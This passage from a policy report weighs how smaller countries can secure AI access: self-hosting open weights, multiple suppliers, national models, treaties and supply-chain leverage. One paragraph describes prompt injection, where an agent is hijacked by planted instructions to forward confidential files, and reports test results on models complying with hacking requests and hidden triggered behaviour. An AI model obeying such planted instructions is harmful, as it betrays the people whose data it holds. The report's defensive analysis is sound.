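| Staff | Eight engineers at $120,000 each | $960,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $1.9 million** |

The prices and salaries are round guesses, but hardware is unlikely to be the only large cost. Engineers account for half the total in this estimate, and a poorer country that pays them less may struggle to keep them.

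If each official uses 200,000 tokens per working day, 90% of them input, the ministry handles a billion tokens a day. The same use would cost about $700,000 a year at Moonshot's prices for the newer K3.1 Pro. The ministry pays an extra $1.2 million a year, or $240 per official, for a service that nobody abroad can switch off. The two options would cost the same at about 2.7 billion tokens a day, if the four servers could handle that load. A ministry that runs many AI agents might use that many.

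IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that publishing weights shifts the cost of computing to the countries that use them. A ministry can reduce that cost by storing each weight in half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality, or by choosing a smaller model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fits on one server, so two copies would need half the hardware.

Ordering and installing the machines might take six months to a year. Renting 32 chips is quicker, but at the late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour, it would cost about $2 million a year excluding staff, roughly twice as much as owning them. The owner could also end the contract.

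A ministry that hosts its own model is protected from a sudden cut-off, but it will eventually need new chips. If America refused to sell them, the ministry could buy Chinese ones. Remler (2026) notes in *Red Lines* that Zhipu's GLM-5 is compatible with Huawei's chips. But in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, so a ministry that chose them might face a new problem with Washington.

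### Whose weights to run

The strongest model for those machines is Chinese, so CFG and Sharma's objection about swapping one dependency for another applies. Sharma compares giving the weights away to Huawei's strategy in telecoms. Beijing's export proposal strengthened the objection. In October, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights* that the proposal signalled a potential shift away from China's longtime embrace of open models, and considered what that would mean for countries seeking control over their own AI.

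"Potential" is the right word, since the draft gives open releases an automatic licence. But national projects still depend on suppliers, including American ones, that could decide to stop releasing open weights. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a mid-year update of its index of government-backed projects, finds that most national models with a known base are adapted from foreign open weights. Three fifths of those bases are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. Meta then closed its best models, though nobody ordered it to. The safest way to use foreign weights is to keep the data and tests from each adaptation, so that engineers can repeat the work on another base.

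What a supplier has put into a model is a separate problem from dependence on that supplier. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has run the most careful tests of political bias. It asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Chinese and English, and measured how often the answers repeated Communist Party talking points. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the results reflect the weights rather than a filter on a Chinese server.

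DeepSeek's R1 scored 9.3 percent in Chinese and 0.9 percent in English. A version released four months later scored 25.7 percent in Chinese and 15.9 percent in English. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent. Remler concludes that Chinese models follow the party line more closely with each generation. The DeepSeek results fit that, but CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a later model, was heavily censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A ministry in Mexico City might therefore see little of this bias, while one in Singapore that works partly in Chinese would see more.

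Smaller countries also have to test models on subjects that American testers would not think of. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about Estonia. A government that holds the weights can at least try to correct such distortions, while customers of a hosted model cannot. In early 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions it had avoided and published the result.

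Security flaws are more serious for most ministries. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages can come across instructions planted by an attacker, such as one to forward confidential files. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned topics that Beijing considers sensitive. This increase is relative, so if 20 programs in 100 had such flaws on neutral topics, up to 30 would have them on sensitive ones.

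Later models may be harder to hijack. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant than the other Chinese open models it had tested, though its safeguards still allowed it to help build cyberattacks. An August commentary from CNAS (2026) mentions a DeepSeek model that complied with every CAISI request for help with hacking and online scams. A ministry should still give more weight to the hijacking results, because an agent that is easy to hijack endangers the ministry itself, while weak refusals mainly endanger the people a criminal might attack. It should also limit what its agents can open or send.

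CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. When CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation came out in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Less than a year later, Lutnick signed the letter that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. The department's interest in promoting American AI is a reason to repeat CAISI's tests, which anyone with the weights can do, but not to ignore them. However, no test can rule out a hidden behaviour that appears only with a trigger nobody has tried.

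### More than one supplier

Signing contracts with several suppliers is the cheapest precaution. A ministry can send its requests through software that works with any of them, and regularly test each model on the ministry's own tasks. This might take a few months and add a modest amount to the annual bill.

Using several suppliers works well against a company that fails, raises prices or retires a model, but badly against a government if all the suppliers are in the same country. Suppose a ministry has a 10 percent chance each year of losing Claude and a 10 percent chance of losing OpenAI's models. If the two losses were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 1 percent. If one American order would cover both companies, it is close to 10 percent. Within the same fortnight in June, Washington restricted Anthropic and got OpenAI to narrow a launch.

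A trailing country therefore needs either a second supplier under another government or an open model it can run at home. For the hardest cyber work, there may be no equally good second supplier outside the United States.

Large buyers can also use their spending to create alternatives. European public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, or 13.6 percent of the EU's GDP. Brookings suggests that governments commit to buying from new AI companies, much as launch orders once supported Airbus. It also suggests making control, security and reciprocal market access conditions of purchase. A firm order can help a company raise money before its product exists. However, hospitals and tax offices could end up using a worse product for years because governments chose it for being European.

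### National and joint models

By mid-2026, governments outside the United States and China had started 184 AI projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS. Four fifths of the projects started in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure such as data centres. About 40 percent of all model projects involve training from scratch, a record share.

| Place | Project | Result or timetable |
|---|---|---|
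| Switzerland | Apertus, trained from scratch | The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and it does so better than Meta's Llama Scout |
| European Union | OpenEuroLLM, trained from scratch, and large AI data centres | The data centres should start running in mid-2028 |
| South Korea | Programmes for computing, models and data | Several national models, including one for shipbuilding |
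| India | 11 projects, more than any other country | Sarvam and Param2, shown at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 |
| Japan | Noetra | A model for text, images and other data expected in 2028, and one for robots in fiscal 2030 |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-Think, released in September 2025 | A reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM | Built on Meta's Llama |

CNAS says all the models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier, and about two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. These models can still be good enough for a particular job. Ticino, for example, needed a translator it could trust with confidential papers, and the ability to prove theorems would not have made a model more useful for that.

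Independence is also a matter of degree. The Gulf states have more money and energy than most countries, yet the Emirati model started from Chinese weights and the Saudi one from American weights. In January 2026, South Korea's government dropped the internet company Naver from its national model competition because Naver had used part of Qwen. That rule protects independence but excludes a quick way to make a better model. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) draws on India and the Emirates to argue that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they don't have to depend on the United States or China.

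Adapting an open model can take weeks or months and cost relatively little. Two days after Washington's June order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, according to Lawfare. The city must have started work before the order, so the release is better evidence of how accessible such projects have become than of a reaction to Washington. Training a competitive model from scratch takes years and far more money. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in 2026 and was still behind. American private investment in AI was $286 billion in 2025, according to Brookings.

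The long timetables are also a problem. If Japan designed a model to match the frontier of late 2026 and delivered it in late 2028, the model would be two years behind. At the pace Epoch AI has measured, a two-year lag is 28 points on its index, four times the gap between open and closed models in 2026. In *Is AI sovereignty possible*, Tabassi (2026) warns of duplicated and stranded public investment and prefers partnerships that reduce the risks of dependence.

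Countries that build a model together can share the cost, but they have to agree on who runs it, where the machines go and whose companies get the contracts. Brookings cites Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced standards and working groups, as a warning that an association cannot replace an operator responsible for a product. A joint lab would need its own budget, a director who could overrule the member states, and customers committed in advance.

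Brookings sees better prospects in hospitals, ports, power grids and factories, where a system's reliability and the data behind it matter more than general ability. South Korea's shipyards, for example, can supply data that no American lab has. A specialised model like this gives the country something to sell, and perhaps to bargain with, but it won't replace Claude for a cyber agency.

Consensus Drift found that 43 of 50 national model projects had released their weights or planned to. Every serious new entrant could therefore help the others, as long as at least one of them produced a model worth downloading.

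### Guarantees

A contract can require an American company to give a customer notice before retiring a model, a refund if the service stops, and help with moving its data. But it can't make the company disobey an American order, and no supplier would promise a foreign ministry that it would break the law. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with such an order in June.

A stronger contract would place a copy of the weights in the customer's country, locked until the service ended. Washington would probably treat that as an export and require a licence, and the company would worry about theft. This arrangement is most plausible for an older model, which would be worth less to a thief but might still be better than nothing for the customer.

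Governments could promise each other access instead. Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025, but it was a memorandum without legal force, and it didn't get Britain an exemption nine months later. A binding treaty would be harder to ignore. But trade treaties usually let a government act to protect its essential security, the reason Washington gave in June.

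A treaty might do more by regulating how a cut-off happens. Sixty days' notice would give a bank time to test an open model, though it would still end up with the weaker model. An agreed list of allied agencies exempt from any general order would help more, because those agencies stand to lose the most. Washington might also accept such a list, since it made a similar one of American organisations on 26 June.

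American analysts have reasons to favour firmer promises. In February, CNAS (2026) attributed much of the interest in national AI to fear that Washington would change the rules, restrict access or use dependence as leverage. In its August update, CNAS urges Washington to make access more predictable. But according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the State Department expanded Pax Silica, its planned American-led bloc for AI and chip supply chains, in the same month as the cut-off. Washington was asking countries to rely more on American technology while Anthropic's best models were unavailable to them.

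The European Union can also retaliate under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. The law applies when another country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services, exclusion from public contracts or weaker protection of intellectual property.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument would probably not have covered the June order, which made no known demand of any European government. It would cover a threat to withdraw Claude unless Poland removed a Chinese supplier's equipment. Even then, the process could take much longer than the June cut-off, which lasted 18 days. The European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member states take further weeks to vote and try negotiation.

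The instrument is more useful as a deterrent against a long dispute. In January 2026, France called for its use when President Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. Trump dropped the threat within days, but he had other reasons, and the EU never started the procedure. Using it against American AI companies would also hurt European businesses, which depend on American cloud services. Kenya's market is too small to make a comparable threat possible.

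### Things the leader needs

Winter-Levy argues that a position in the AI supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those where middle powers face the greatest risks. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Other countries have electricity and land for data centres.

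These goods are hard to use as a threat. The machines ASML has already delivered would keep making chips, so withholding new ones would take a year or more to have an effect. Withholding repairs would work faster, but the damage would begin in Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips and would have done nothing to the Netherlands. South Korea could disrupt American companies sooner by stopping memory shipments, but it would lose one of its largest sources of export income.

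Washington has leverage over these suppliers too. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, and Brookings notes that American rules can cover some chip equipment made abroad with American technology. The Dutch position is therefore better suited to discouraging a cut-off than to winning concessions. It costs nothing to maintain as long as ASML stays ahead, but a country without such a company would need decades to build one. Winter-Levy cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as an example of how well such an investment can turn out, but few succeed.

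Sites and energy are available sooner. The writer Anton Leicht has proposed that Europe combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Caffarra (2026) argues that this and related proposals to offer American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in return for access would deepen Europe's dependence.

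A host country's leverage depends largely on whether the data centre has been built. Before then, the American company can go elsewhere, so the host has to offer good terms. Once billions of dollars of chips are in the country, the company can't easily move them. In an emergency, the host could even take over the chips and run an open model on them, though that would end its hopes of further American investment. Caffarra is right if Europe pays the subsidies and gets only a promise of access. The bargain is better if the host also gets a guaranteed share of the computing power for its own use.

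### China's position

China already has an alternative to American models, so it mainly needs chips. Domestic chips protect its labs from American export controls, and the state has been willing to forgo some American chips to develop them. When Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models help China's chipmakers. A lab that adapts a popular model to Huawei's chips gives customers a reason to buy those chips.

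Huawei has published a plan for new chips each year to 2028, but manufacturing is the weak point. ASML can't sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese factories have to use older equipment, which makes advanced chips harder and more expensive to produce in large numbers. MiniMax's claims about running M4 on Huawei hardware suggest that running models on Chinese chips is already practical, but they don't show that China can make enough chips to train every lab's next flagship.

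Rare earths have given Beijing its most effective leverage over Washington. China refines about 90% of these metals, which are used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and industrial motors. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them and for related magnets. In May, Ford stopped production at its Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

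In June 2025, the two governments agreed that China would approve licences and the United States would lift new restrictions on chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine parts. The H20 decision followed in July. Lutnick linked it to the talks over magnets, which would make it part of what Washington gave in exchange for Chinese supplies. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that China hawks instead saw it as a conciliatory move meant to win concessions in later trade talks. In both accounts, Washington was using AI chips to get something it wanted more from China.

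Beijing went much further on 9 October 2025, when it claimed the right to license foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later, the two sides agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept its April licensing system. The United States halved a 20 percent tariff and suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

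In 2026, China's control over rare earths mostly led to American restraint. It was probably a large part of the reason the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. But it didn't prevent the order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies, or the November rule against renting chips to Chinese labs abroad. China has got tariff relief, software and some chips this way, but not an end to the controls that hold its labs back. None of the known concessions gave it access to an American model.

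The threat also weakens with use. In July 2025, the Pentagon bought a stake in the American miner MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. New mines and refineries take years, so China probably keeps most of its leverage until late in the decade.

China's technology catalogue gives it little leverage by comparison, because withholding a model would hurt Brazil and Indonesia more than the United States. Licensing models only to members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation would work better. Ma reports that in July 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation. The Jamestown Foundation compares it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing initiated in 2014. But the bank's members had to apply for loans, whereas Chinese labs have already released their models to everyone.

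Open release has a different purpose, which is to deny the United States a monopoly. In the earlier illustration, it removes 60 points of Washington's leverage over the bank, and Beijing doesn't have to negotiate with anyone. However, the labs lose revenue, and the strategy fails where open models are weak, as in advanced cyber work.

### If both suppliers close

Washington and Beijing might restrict supply at the same time, either by agreement or for separate reasons. A trailing country's position would then depend on what it had arranged beforehand.

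| What the country has | Only Washington restricts | Both restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with two American labs | Nothing | Nothing |
| An open model rented from a foreign cloud | A current model, if the host may still serve it | An ageing model, on the same condition |
| Saved weights, its own chips and engineers | A current model, with upgrades | An ageing model that nobody can switch off |
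| The same, and a share in a good joint model | A current model, with upgrades | A model that keeps improving, some way behind |
| The same, and something American companies need | Possibly frontier access for a few agencies | Possibly frontier access for a few agencies |

Running saved weights on the country's own chips is the only protection that works on the first day in every scenario, but the weights lose value steadily. In the illustration, the bank's open model trails the frontier by 10 points at the start and by 30 after a year without releases. If the gap keeps growing at that rate, it reaches 50 points after two years and 70 after three. A joint model that stayed 18 months behind the frontier would hold the gap at 30 points.

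No government-backed model trained from scratch seems to be that close yet, and a new project might take two years to get there. A country that starts only after the releases stop would reach a shortfall of 50 before the joint model arrived. This is the best argument for funding a joint model while Chinese weights are still free, even though doing so looks wasteful. Amazon, Meta or France's Mistral might continue to publish good models and make the project unnecessary, but Amazon and Meta are American and could face the same restrictions.

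Kenya can afford the saved model, and probably a small share in a joint one. A group of middle powers could fund the lab, and the Netherlands or South Korea could add bargaining power that the others lack. The members would need to agree in advance to use that power for one another, because a Dutch government is unlikely to risk ASML's business to help a Kenyan ministry once the dispute has started.

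None of these combinations replaces a frontier model for finding software flaws before attackers do. Washington and Beijing are also most likely to restrict the supply of models for this work together, since both fear attacks on their own networks. A cyber agency would still need one of them to guarantee it access, and its government would have to negotiate that guarantee while both were still competing for customers.
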